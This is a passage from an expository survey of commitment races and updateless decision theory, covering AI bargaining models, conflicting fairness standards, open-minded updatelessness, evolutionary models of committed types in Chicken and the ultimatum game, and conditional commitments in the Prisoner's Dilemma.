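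This is a good answer to the worry that speed alone will decide the race. An agent can study mathematics and bargaining for years before it looks at particular opponents, a precaution Kokotajlo has also suggested. But the other side can put off looking too. If both then commit before they look, they again face the game in this section's first table. They will know more mathematics but may still have wrong beliefs about each other.

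Conditional policies don't remove the difficulty either. DiGiovanni grants in a 2023 essay that an updateless agent can prepare for basic contingencies, since its policy specifies what to do in each case. But the agent still has an incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on the other side's, and if both sides do this, their demands may be incompatible.

### A model of bargaining between AI systems

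*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how such a clash could arise when agents commit gradually while learning about each other. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, want the same resource, which could be computing power, a legal settlement or the content of the guidelines for a successor they train together. Each will bargain through a program, a procedure that can take the other's program into account. T is the moment when each first knows which single program the other has committed to.

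Before T, each agent can do one of three things at any time:

- It can credibly commit to some limit on its program, for example never to accept less than 50%. It can also commit indirectly, by adopting a particular decision theory or by handing over its remaining decisions to a successor.
- It can open or close a channel through which it learns what the other has committed to.
- It can prepare, by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

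After T, the programs take over. Each reports its demands and what it will do if the talks fail, which may be to leave the resource alone or start a conflict. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource accordingly. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, each carries out the action it reported.

In DiGiovanni's example program, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept that. Otherwise she accepts no less than 50%, and fights if they disagree. She is harder to exploit than an agent who gives way to whoever commits first, and she still reaches an agreement with anyone content with half, but she and Bob fight if he has locked in a demand for 70%.

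An agent might deliberately stay ignorant by closing its channel. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. She can close her channel to show him that it won't. The danger is that Bob closes his channel for the same reason.

DiGiovanni calls the model qualitative, and it gives no probability of conflict. It covers only two agents, so neither has a reputation to protect. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. DiGiovanni expects these simplifications to have little effect on which measures against conflict are most promising.

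Unlike most of the economic models, this model doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. Before T, their beliefs about each other's commitments may be badly wrong, like those of the two agents in Chicken who each put the chance of a commitment at 4%. Equilibrium assumes that the players predict each other correctly, which agents who commit before they learn about each other have had little chance to do. That is a reason to drop the assumption, though an economist could object that a model without it rules out very little.

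### Different standards of fairness

Two agents that commit only to fair demands could still end up in conflict if they define fairness differently. Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each think for a while about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

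The two standards can differ a good deal. Suppose Ann and Ben can share 10 units of a resource, and Ben has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann two thirds of her maximum of 10 and Ben two thirds of his maximum of 5, or about 6.67 and 3.33. If each adopts the more favorable standard, Ann asks for 6.67 and Ben asks for 5. Their demands total 11.67 units, more than the 10 available, even though both sincerely want no more than a fair share.

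Laboratory bargaining shows a similar pattern. Crawford's lecture reviews experiments that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran around 1980, in which pairs had to agree how to divide 100 lottery tickets or get nothing. Each person's share of the tickets was her chance of winning her own prize, typically $5 for one and $20 for the other. When people knew only their own prize, almost all divided the tickets equally. When both knew both prizes, they also had reason to consider giving 80 tickets to the person with the $5 prize, so that each could expect $4 on average. Agreements then averaged about halfway between these two divisions and varied much more. Across the experiments, 8% to 33% of pairs failed to agree. Failure was most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard for dividing the tickets, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

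A shared standard can make commitments nearly harmless. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros. One person proposed a division, and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, only the responder could make an unbreakable commitment to a minimum beforehand. In another, both could.

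Self-interested responders should have committed to 10 of the 12 euros, and proposers had nothing to gain by committing. Instead, responders committed to roughly half, and so did proposers when they could commit. In late rounds almost no money was lost in either version, while people who could not commit still lost some through rejected offers. But the participants had an obvious fair division of the 12 euros and several rounds in which to learn how others behaved, and agents who commit before they first meet may have neither.

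Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who looks committed. He proposes a rule for responding to demands that seem unfair. Let f be the share the responder thinks is fair for the other side, and d the larger share the other side demands. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below f/d. The demander then gets slightly less than f on average, so she would have done better to ask for f, and committing early does not help her. For example, if the fair split of 10 is 5 each, the responder accepts a demand for 6 slightly less than five times in six.

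The rule also limits the damage when two agents disagree about what is fair. Suppose they have 10 to divide and each thinks that its own fair share is 5.5. Each therefore thinks that the other deserves 4.5. If one of them demands 5.5, the other accepts with a probability of at most

4.5 / 5.5 = 9/11,

or about 82%.

| | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|
| Demands 4.5, always accepted | 4.5 | 5.5 |
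| Demands 5.5, accepted 9 times in 11 | 4.5 | 3.68 |
| Demands 5.5, always refused | 0 | 0 |

Together the two lose 1.82 on average, much better than losing all 10. The further apart their standards are, the more they lose. If each thinks it deserves 7, a demand for 7 succeeds at most three times in seven, and more than half the pie goes to waste on average.

A demander who knows the responder's policy and cares only about the result will ask for 4.5. If she doesn't adapt to the responder, the losses continue, which was DiGiovanni's objection to proposals of this kind. Kokotajlo accepts that agents who follow such rules would avoid the race if few of the agents they meet are already committed to harming anyone who resists. The remaining worry is that people will build AI systems that don't reason this way.

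Wei Dai doubts that the problem has a good solution even in theory. The rule covers a single game in which the responder already knows what is fair, and Dai sees no way to turn the reasoning behind it into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing properties a solution should have, and that he could not derive a solution from first principles either.

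## Committing before one knows enough

An updateless agent keeps acting on its prior even after events show that the prior was badly wrong. If it chose its policy in a hurry, as agents in a commitment race have reason to do, it may be stuck with mistakes it made when it knew very little.

### An opponent who dares whatever he predicts

When Ben moves first in Chicken, Ann's policy of daring whatever he does gets her 0, because he predicts it and yields. Macé and colleagues add a second type of opponent, who dares whatever he predicts Ann will do. They call this type "crazy", though it can include rational opponents who prefer a crash to yielding or who have committed themselves because of some view about fairness. It also includes anyone who dares by mistake or because he wrongly expected Ann to yield.

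Let p be the prior probability that Ben is unresponsive in this way. If he yields, Ann should dare, so her policy only needs to specify what she does if he dares.

| Ann's answer if Ben dares | Ben is responsive | Ben is unresponsive | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Yield | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Yielding is better when p is above 1/10, the same threshold as for refusing threats with a demand of 1 and a harm of 10.

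Suppose Ann puts p at 5% and plans to dare. If she then sees Ben dare, she knows he is unresponsive, because a responsive Ben would have yielded. She dares anyway, even though she knows yielding would save her 9. If 5% was accurate, her policy loses her 0.5 on average, which is better than the 1 she would lose by planning to yield. But if 40% of opponents are unresponsive, it loses her 4 on average, and she will stick to it whatever she sees Ben do.

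If Ann instead overestimates p, she yields when she should have stood firm and loses at most 1 more than she had to. She can lose up to 9 more if she underestimates it.

### A possibility Ann had never thought of

Ann may also have given the second type no probability because it never occurred to her that such people exist. Macé and colleagues call this unawareness and compare it to playing a board game without knowing one of its crucial rules. Ann plans to dare, certain that Ben will yield. She thinks of opponents who dare regardless only after Ben has dared.

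A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to her plan, so she crashes into every unresponsive opponent she meets. Her plan may also stop making sense, for example if she discovers a rule that forbids her planned move. She then needs a fallback, such as the permitted policy closest to the old one.

An open-minded updateless agent revises her prior when she thinks of something new. She then follows the policy she now thinks she should have committed to at the outset. Ben's move brings the second, unresponsive type to her attention, but she doesn't treat the move as evidence about which type he is. Instead, she asks what probability she should have given to unresponsive opponents before the game began. If the answer is 3%, she dares, as a closed-minded agent would. If it is 50%, she yields. An updateful agent who saw Ben dare would yield in both cases.

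Macé and colleagues mostly leave open the difficult question of where the new probability comes from. They get 50% by giving each type the same probability, which they call unrealistic. Ann might do better to think about how evolution shapes the agents she is likely to meet. One popular rule for such revisions keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. But it doesn't directly limit the probability of the new possibility, and Ann's choice in this game depends entirely on that probability.

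### How an opponent can exploit an open mind

Macé and colleagues define two kinds of open-minded agent:

- An ex ante optimal one always switches to the policy that is best by her revised prior, among those that fit what she has already done.
- An unexploitable one does the same unless switching would let an opponent exploit her, in which case she keeps to a policy that was acceptable before.

The danger comes from a responsive Ben who knows about both types from the start. Suppose that Ann's revised prior would put p at 50%. If she is the first kind of agent, the game goes like this:

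1. Ann plans to dare whatever Ben does, and expects him to yield.
2. Ben foresees that if he dares, she will think of the unresponsive type.
3. He also foresees that daring will then look worth −5 to her and yielding −1, so she will yield.
4. He dares and gets 0. She yields and gets −1.

If Ben had expected her to ignore the new possibility, he would have yielded, and she would have got 0.

Ann's policy here cannot be both ex ante optimal and safe from exploitation. When Ben dares, she can't tell which type he is, so she has to respond to both types in the same way. She must dare to protect herself from the responsive type, but yielding is best by her revised prior. Similar conflicts can arise whenever an opponent can show her something that changes her mind in his favour. Changing her mind hurts her in the cases where he exploits it, but it is still the best policy across all the cases.

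Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version. If Ann accepts her revised prior, holding out means choosing a policy worth −5 over one worth −1 to make sure nobody exploits her. They think this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. Ann is no worse off than someone who knew about both types all along and put p at 50%. That person would have planned to yield, and a responsive Ben would have dared against her too.

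One reader objected that a commitment loses its value if the agent can revoke it. Ann wins at Chicken because Ben thinks she will not back down, and if a new idea can make her back down, he has a reason to give her one. However, she loses only to opponents who exploit this, and by her revised prior those losses are smaller than what she gains by not crashing into the others. The reader also thought that she should have allowed for errors in her model from the start. She can do this by giving some probability to "something I haven't thought of", which may make her slower to commit. But when a specific possibility occurs to her, she still has to decide whether to act on the old prior or a new one.

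Kokotajlo suspected that commitment races would start again, because agents could commit to outlandish strategies and expect others to notice, revise their priors and give way. The reply was that opponents gain only by making Ann aware of things she would have wanted to know from the start. This is reassuring if she ends up with a fairly complete picture, but an opponent can choose what to reveal. Ben can make sure she knows that unresponsive drivers exist without revealing how many responsive drivers imitate them.

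An open-minded agent may also have reasons to adopt a closed-minded policy. Macé and colleagues mention that others may find such a policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. Ann would then have to weigh that advantage against the risk that she has missed something important.

### Information that helps and information that exposes

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless theories, sees a basic trade-off behind these cases. If an agent lets a later act depend on new information, she can respond better to her situation, but whoever controls that information gains some control over the act. If Ann's choice depends on Ben's move, she never crashes, but Ben can make her yield by daring. Many intermediate theories have an agent respond to some kinds of information and ignore others.

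Soto argues that an agent cannot avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If the agent's way of deciding depends on everything she has learned, opponents can exploit that dependence, and if it doesn't, she is being updateless about the information it ignores. She therefore has to decide in advance what to respond to, and she can judge this only by her prior. Soto knows of no rule that would give the right answer whatever the prior, so agents with different priors may make different choices and clash.

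Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. In his view, such an agent responds to what she learns as her past self would have wanted, so knowing more can't harm her unless someone punishes her just for having learned something. Punishing her for that would normally leave the punisher worse off.

Soto agreed, and admitted that calling updateless agents "scared" of information was an exaggeration. However much an agent knows, the trade-off is whether to let an act depend on the information. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an agent with a good policy can safely read anything, but it doesn't explain how she gets a good policy. She may first need to learn a lot about other agents, and if what she learns changes her policy, those agents can exploit that.

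Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help. Soto points out that some tasks, like beating a human at Go, stay equally hard as an agent improves, so a sufficiently capable agent will succeed at them. Beating a copy of oneself doesn't get easier, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because better reasoners find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a little more than their share.

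### Committing before doing the mathematics

An agent can be ignorant of mathematical facts as well as coin tosses. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers a version of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. An AI system has to write a program that will face this predictor. The system can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. The system receives whatever the program wins and bears whatever it loses.

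The system only has to decide whether its program should pay when asked. Choosing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins 10,000 if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. If the system thinks each is equally likely, the bet is worth 4,950, just as with a fair coin, so it writes a program that pays. If the digit is even, the program can prove it, and a powerful enough program may find it as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. The program still has to pay 100 for the sake of a world that could not have existed.

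It isn't clear that the predictor's offer makes sense. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done after finding that the digit was even. But an agent who checked correctly would have found that it was odd. Nesov suggested that the predictor could alter the agent's program so that its test for oddness gives the opposite result, and see what the altered program does. Wei Dai objected that the answer would depend on arbitrary details of how the predictor makes the change. He also asked whether the agent should still pay if the predictor used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi.

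*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) gives another reason why this kind of updatelessness is harder. In the usual models, the agent knows all of mathematics at the start, so she can choose a complete policy that her later selves can follow without thinking. An agent who is still learning mathematics can't write out such a policy, so she has to hand control to a later self who knows more than she does and whose reasoning she can't follow. People who want a more capable AI system to act on their behalf face the same difficulty.

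If the early agent gets something wrong, the mistake may be permanent. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) objects that an agent who is updateless about mathematics may follow a bad strategy forever because she was once wrong about a mathematical fact. The danger grows the further back the prior goes. Some defenders of updatelessness would go back to before the agent existed, since someone may have studied her code when deciding whether to create her, but an agent reasoning from that point knows almost nothing about the world.

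The alternative proposed there is for the agent to choose her commitments by EDT, using everything she knows at the time. She would do well in any Newcomb-like problem she foresaw. But she would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if she first heard of the game after losing the toss. And if she could rewrite herself from the moment of her creation, she might still make her commitments while she knew very little.

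Another compromise is to ignore observations but accept the results of computation. An agent who does this never has a reason to avoid thinking. She still pays the driver in the hitchhiker problem and takes one box when both boxes are transparent. She loses when a predictor bets on digits of pi. The reader who proposed the compromise thought such bets would be rare, and that the agent could sometimes prepare for them with an ordinary commitment.

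Soto had three objections:

- The line between computation and observation is not sharp. An agent who reads a digit of pi off a calculator has observed something and learned some mathematics. In an example from another discussion, an ordinary fact is locked in a safe, and the combination is the answer to a mathematical problem.
- Other agents may not observe the same restraint, and may exploit those who do.
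- An agent who plans to patch the gaps with commitments has to choose those commitments before she has done much thinking, so they may be bad ones.

The second objection is the most serious in Chicken. If Ann adapts to whatever she can work out from Ben's program, he has a reason to write one that dares no matter what she does. The compromise stops him from exploiting what Ann sees, but he can still exploit what she can calculate.

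### Demski's case for learning which prior to use

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) starts from a counterfactual mugging that never ends. The predictor tosses a coin once, and it lands tails. He then asks the agent for 100 every week, always because of that same toss. If the coin had landed heads, he would have given her 10,000 for every week in which she would have paid after tails.

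Judged by the agent's prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski expects many people to accept this for a few weeks but to feel foolish by the hundredth week. Paying is even harder to accept if the predictor uses a digit of pi.

Demski's main argument is about the agent's prior. People who say that UDT recommends paying assume that this prior matches the problem and contains nothing else that matters. Real agents have to find out what problem they are in, so they must start with a broad prior that includes many strange possibilities. One of these might be Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to act like an updateful agent. If an updateless agent's prior gives enough weight to Lizard World, she refuses to pay on Earth, however much evidence she gets that there are no lizards.

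Even a small probability can change her policy if the reward is large enough. Suppose she gives Lizard World a probability of one in a million. Refusing a single counterfactual mugging on Earth lowers her expected payoff under the prior by 4,950, so a reward of about 5 billion is enough to make her refuse.

Wei Dai answered that ordinary Bayesian agents have this problem too. Someone who thinks a god will reward her after death for never eating apples may avoid apples all her life. Demski replied that such a person can at least lower the probability she assigns to the god's existence as evidence comes in. An updateless agent may notice the same evidence, but the weight of Lizard World in her choice of policy does not change.

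To avoid this, Demski considers agents who are updateless about each thing they learn, but only for a while. They choose policies by a prior that includes their older observations, and every observation eventually becomes part of it. An agent who absorbed each fact after a year would pay the predictor 52 times and then stop. She would lose 5,200, but would have gained 520,000 if the coin had landed heads. Demski uses this to illustrate how updatelessness can conflict with learning and does not insist that every rational agent work this way.

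A second idea is to treat the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has 500 and the predictor will come five times. She wants to maximize the product of what she would end up with in the two worlds, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

| Times she pays | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
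| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

She does best to pay twice. Demski admits that this is only a sketch. The version of her in the world where she pays gets nothing in return, so she would have no reason to agree unless the deal were part of a larger one.

A strict defender of UDT can reply that the agent gives up money in one world only when her prior gives her a good reason to, and that a theory on which she eventually ignores that reason must be worse. Demski answers that a reason that comes from the prior is not always a good one. In Demski's example, people can build an AI system that follows UDT and has exactly the right goals, and they only have to give it a prior. They want it to use their own, but they have only narrowed that down to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture of the two would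 lead to disaster. They would surely want the system to find out which candidate was right and then use it. Demski thinks that people are in the same position themselves, since they are still working out which prior they should have.

The defender can also argue that an agent who eventually updates will want to rewrite herself not to update. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that a follower of UDT would leave herself unchanged either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since proved, in *Understanding Trust*, that an agent who chooses her whole policy at once by UDT never strictly prefers to modify herself, provided that the value she expects from a policy depends only on how it makes her behave outwardly. They don't find this result very satisfying, because one calculation settles everything in advance and the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices she can't predict.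 For a version that chooses one act at a time, they also had to assume that its separate choices never lock it into a bad overall policy. Neither result resolves the worry about Lizard World, since an agent can be content with her decision theory and still have a foolish prior.

Another reader of Demski's essay doubted that an agent can know in advance which updates are safe. Someone might punish her for revising her view of which prior is right, just as Ben exploits Ann for revising hers. When proving theorems, Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when it does. Demski also thought that an agent could get some of the benefits of both approaches by paying the predictor only some of the time. The reader replied that on each visit the agent must still either act on what she now knows about the coin or pay as if she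 didn't know it.

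## How committed types fare in a population

Macé and colleagues suggest that the share of drivers who will dare no matter what Ann does may depend on the evolutionary processes that produced these drivers. If drivers who do well leave more successors or attract more imitators, their way of deciding spreads.

Replicator dynamics is a model in which agents meet at random and a type's share of the population grows when its average payoff is above the average for everyone. If type i has share xᵢ and average payoff fᵢ, and the average for everyone is F, the share changes at the rate

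dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − F).

### Darers and yielders

Suppose some drivers always dare and the rest always yield, and let x be the share of darers. A darer's average payoff is −10x and a yielder's is −0.5 − 0.5x, the same payoffs Ann compared when she decided whether to commit.

| Share of darers | Darer's average | Yielder's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.10 | −0.505 |
| 5.3% | −0.526 | −0.526 |
| 20% | −2.00 | −0.60 |

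The two averages are equal when x is 1/19, or about 5.3%. Darers do better than yielders below that share and multiply, and they do worse above it and decline, so the population settles there. This is an example of frequency dependence, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. Selection leaves the population worse off than it would be without darers, when everyone would average −0.5, but a few darers entering a population of yielders would still multiply.

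### Threats that are rarely tested

*Commitment* (Skyrms, 2008) begins with the doomsday machine from the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The machine will destroy all human life if an enemy attacks its builders. It also goes off if anyone tampers with it, because the builders would want to disable it after an attack. Skyrms asks whether selection would weed out people who carry out threats against their own interest, and uses the ultimatum game to test this. In the game, one player offers the other part of a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who refuses a low offer gives up money and gets nothing in return.

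A simplified version of the game shows why such people might survive. The sum is 10, the possible offers are 5 and 2, and every pair plays twice, so that each player makes one offer and receives one. There are three types. Greedy agents offer 2 and accept anything. Enforcers offer 5 and refuse 2. Easygoing agents offer 5 and accept anything.

| Total payoff to | Meeting a greedy agent | Meeting an enforcer | Meeting an easygoing agent |
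|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Enforcer | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Easygoing agent | 7 | 10 | 10 |

In a population of only greedy agents and enforcers, enforcers do better once they make up more than half of it, and then they take over. Below half, they die out. Enforcers therefore do best when they are common, unlike darers in Chicken, who do best when they are rare.

Enforcers can still lose ground by chance once the greedy agents are gone, because easygoing agents then do just as well. If enforcers fall below three eighths of the population, a greedy newcomer averages more than 10 and can spread again. Whenever a few greedy agents are present, an easygoing agent earns 2 more than an enforcer from each meeting with a greedy agent, so enforcers lose ground faster when these meetings are more frequent.

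Players in this game cannot see each other's types. An enforcer among other enforcers therefore gains nothing from her own willingness to refuse, since an easygoing player gets the same fair offers. She would benefit from her commitment only if others could notice it.

### Emotions as guarantees

Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, suggested that emotions can bind people as a contract does and that people's faces show these commitments. Frank (1987) developed this view in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. An angry person carries out a threat without weighing the consequences, and a person who would feel guilty keeps a promise she could safely break. Frank's example is the blush, which is embarrassing when it gives away a lie but valuable to someone who needs to be trusted. Parfit's original hitchhiker also blushed, but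 he had no guilt to make him pay, so his blush only revealed that he would not keep his promise.

Frank's later book also explains why cheats don't disappear, in an argument that Collins (2012) summarizes in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. If everyone is honest, nobody bothers to check for honesty, so cheats thrive. If nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people take great trouble to find one another and profit from trade. The population ends up with some of each. Frank thinks emotions are reliable signals because they are hard to fake. Collins doubts this, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. If cheats fail mainly because people eventually find them out, reputation explains much of what Frank attributes to emotion. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject the game-theoretic model behind the theory, which they take to be Gauthier's constrained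 maximization, and ask how much of the theory is left without it.

*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) reviews experiments on whether people respond to such signals. In one, participants played an ultimatum game over a dollar. Before making an offer, each saw a written demand and a short video of the responder, who was really an actress. When she demanded 70%, participants offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference, presumably because people already believed she would refuse anything lower. Anger seems to make a doubtful threat more credible. But the actress had learned to produce the expression for the experiment, so the result shows that faked anger can also work.

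In another experiment, people talked before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not their smiles looked heartfelt. Their partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate, though some other studies have found that they are.

### When others can see a preference

Economists have a general method for such questions, the "indirect evolutionary approach", which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes it as working on two timescales. In the short run, people have fixed preferences and reach an equilibrium in which each does what she likes best. In the long run, the preferences that bring the highest material payoffs spread. An unselfish or vengeful preference usually lowers its owner's payoff directly, by making her pass up gains, but it can raise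 her payoff indirectly, by changing how others treat her.

In Chicken, how well committed types do depends heavily on whether others can recognize them. Suppose that 1% of drivers are so proud that they would rather crash than yield, and that the rest care only about the payoffs in the table. If everyone can see who is proud, the others yield to proud drivers and play the mixed equilibrium among themselves. Proud drivers get an average payoff of −0.10 and the others get −0.53, so the proud share grows until it reaches about 5.5% of drivers.

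If drivers can't see each other's preferences, the ordinary ones know only that 1% of the people they meet are proud. In equilibrium, ordinary drivers dare about 4.3% of the time, which brings the overall rate of daring to 1/19. Proud and ordinary drivers both average −0.53, so pride brings no advantage. If more than 1/19 of drivers are proud, ordinary drivers always yield and do better than proud ones.

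More generally, when people meet at random and know each other's preferences, selection usually favours some departure from self-interest. When preferences are private, selection leads back to self-interest, as Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 2001 and Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007. This doesn't rule out the enforcers. The fair split in the ultimatum game is a Nash equilibrium, and people who care only about money could also reach it if they expected others to refuse low offers.

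A rare but clear signal of someone's preferences can affect a population more than a frequent but vague one. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that a strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who changes strategy alone does worse, can become unstable if people get a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences, even very rarely. For example, mutual defection is a strict equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but newcomers who cooperate when they recognize each other, and defect otherwise, gain on those rare occasions and lose nothing on the rest. By contrast, *A note on evolution of preferences* proves that all strict equilibria remain stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often people receive it.

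These models usually leave out agents who lie about their preferences. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that results that rely on visible preferences are vulnerable to mimics, who signal a preference for cooperation and then defect on cooperators. In its own model, the abilities to deceive and to detect deception evolve along with the preferences.

Unselfish preferences can spread even when hidden if people with similar preferences meet more often than they would under random matching. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) considers the case where people choose their partners by their preferences. It finds that selfish preferences can then fail, but so can preferences for the most efficient outcome.

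### Topper's followers of FDT

The economic models let preferences evolve while everyone chooses rationally given their own preferences. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) lets decision theories compete instead. In the main simulation, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs. After every 100 rounds, the program copies 1% of the agents and removes 1%. Agents with high scores are more likely to be copied, and those with low scores are more likely to be removed. The program also changes 0.1% of the agents to a random type.

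The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 7 and mutual defection earns each 4. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. A third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect, as followers of CDT would, and a third follow FDT. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. A follower of FDT assumes that any other follower who gets the same signal will make the same choice, so she cooperates when the signal indicates FDT and defects otherwise. In the first generation, followers of FDT average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT later takes over the population.

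When signals are right 60% of the time or less, followers of FDT always defect and spread no faster than defectors, but they start to win at about 65%. If defectors begin with a large majority, followers of FDT take over only if the program keeps turning agents into random types. Without these mutations, the ratio of defectors to FDT followers stays at around nine to one. According to Topper, FDT followers start cooperating with each other only once the two groups are about equal. Random changes of type also push the groups towards equal numbers, so the early part of the rise is not evidence that FDT was doing better.

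All types in this model are equally honest. Suppose one adds a mimic who always defects but gives off the "FDT" signal 90% of the time. In a population that follows FDT, an ordinary member averages 6.7 and a lone mimic averages

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

Mimics therefore spread. FDT followers who know how common mimics are cooperate until mimics make up four ninths of the population. From that point everyone defects and gets 4. Topper's conclusion that FDT cannot be invaded holds for the types in the simulation, but not for mimics.

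The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box holds 1,000, the other may hold 10,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Followers of FDT average 9,910 and followers of CDT average 1,100, so FDT spreads very quickly. When the prizes and the predictor's accuracy were random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs.

In the third game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two thirds of the average. A third of the agents guess at random. Followers of FDT guess 21.05, the correct answer, and followers of CDT guess 23.68. The guesses differ because Topper assumes that followers of CDT ignore one another when they estimate the average. If they expected the other followers of CDT to guess as accurately as they do, both groups would correctly guess 20. Topper admits that this treatment of CDT is rather shallow.

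### Whether the commitment is costless

An agent that follows FDT gets the benefit of a contract without paying for one. Topper calls this "costless commitment" and says it is a matter of degree when prediction is imperfect.

His own version of the hitchhiker problem shows how large the degree can be. The driver is right 70% of the time, death counts as a loss of 1,000,000, and the ride costs 1,000. A traveller who would pay expects to lose

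0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,700,

which is much better than the 700,000 that a follower of CDT expects to lose. But if she could sign a contract that the driver was sure to believe, she would lose only the 1,000 and the cost of the contract. It would be worth up to 299,700 to her. Even with a driver who is right 99% of the time, she should be willing to pay nearly 10,000 for one. FDT spares her the fee, but a contract is also a way of being believed, and FDT doesn't provide that.

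With threats, a misreading hurts the agent in another way, because she has to carry out her threat exactly when she is misread, whereas a traveller whom a driver misjudges never has to keep her promise. Suppose that Ben moves first in Chicken and predicts Ann correctly 95% of the time. If her policy is to dare, he wrongly expects her to yield one time in twenty, and they crash. She loses 0.5 on average. She could avoid that loss by pulling off her steering wheel where he can't miss it.

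### Whether spreading is a sign of being rational

Topper hopes that the simulations will "dissolve some philosophical questions of what it means to be rational". The simulations are unlikely to persuade a defender of CDT, because they only compute averages that neither side disputes.

Selection also acts only on behaviour. In Topper's Prisoner's Dilemma, followers of FDT, Gauthier's constrained maximizers and people who simply felt loyal to their own kind would all act the same way. They would spread equally fast, so their success cannot show which of them reasons correctly. A type's number of successors also doesn't measure how well it does by its own standards. A proud driver prefers crashing to yielding, but her payoff for a crash in the model is still −10.

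A decision theory is also supposed to work in every problem, but most of these models contain a single game. *Smart Transformations* (2015) proposes comparing types by their average results across a whole class of games. That is a fairer test, but the winner depends on which games are in the class and how often each occurs. Topper's three games contain no threats. Adding Chicken would fill that gap, and a type that always dares cannot take over a population playing Chicken.

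The models are more useful to Ann as a source for her prior. If selection in Chicken has shaped the drivers she meets, about one in nineteen will dare whatever she does. She should plan to yield to a driver who dares only if that share reaches one in ten, so her best policy is to dare. But the one-in-nineteen figure holds only while most drivers yield, and fewer will yield if others reason as she does.

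## Conditional commitments and agreements that make conflict cheaper

A commitment to a fixed act can win Ann a game of Chicken, but it is useless to her in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give that game these payoffs:

| Ann's payoff, Ben's payoff | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

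*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. If Ann binds herself to cooperate, Ben gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so he defects and she gets 0. If she binds herself to defect, he also defects, because he gets 1 instead of 0. Committing to randomize between the two doesn't help, since he gains 1 by defecting whatever she does.

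A conditional commitment can give the other side a reason to cooperate, because it depends on what that side has committed to. Suppose Ann binds herself to cooperate if Ben commits to cooperating, and to defect otherwise. Ben now gets 3 if he commits to cooperating and at most 1 if he doesn't, so he commits.

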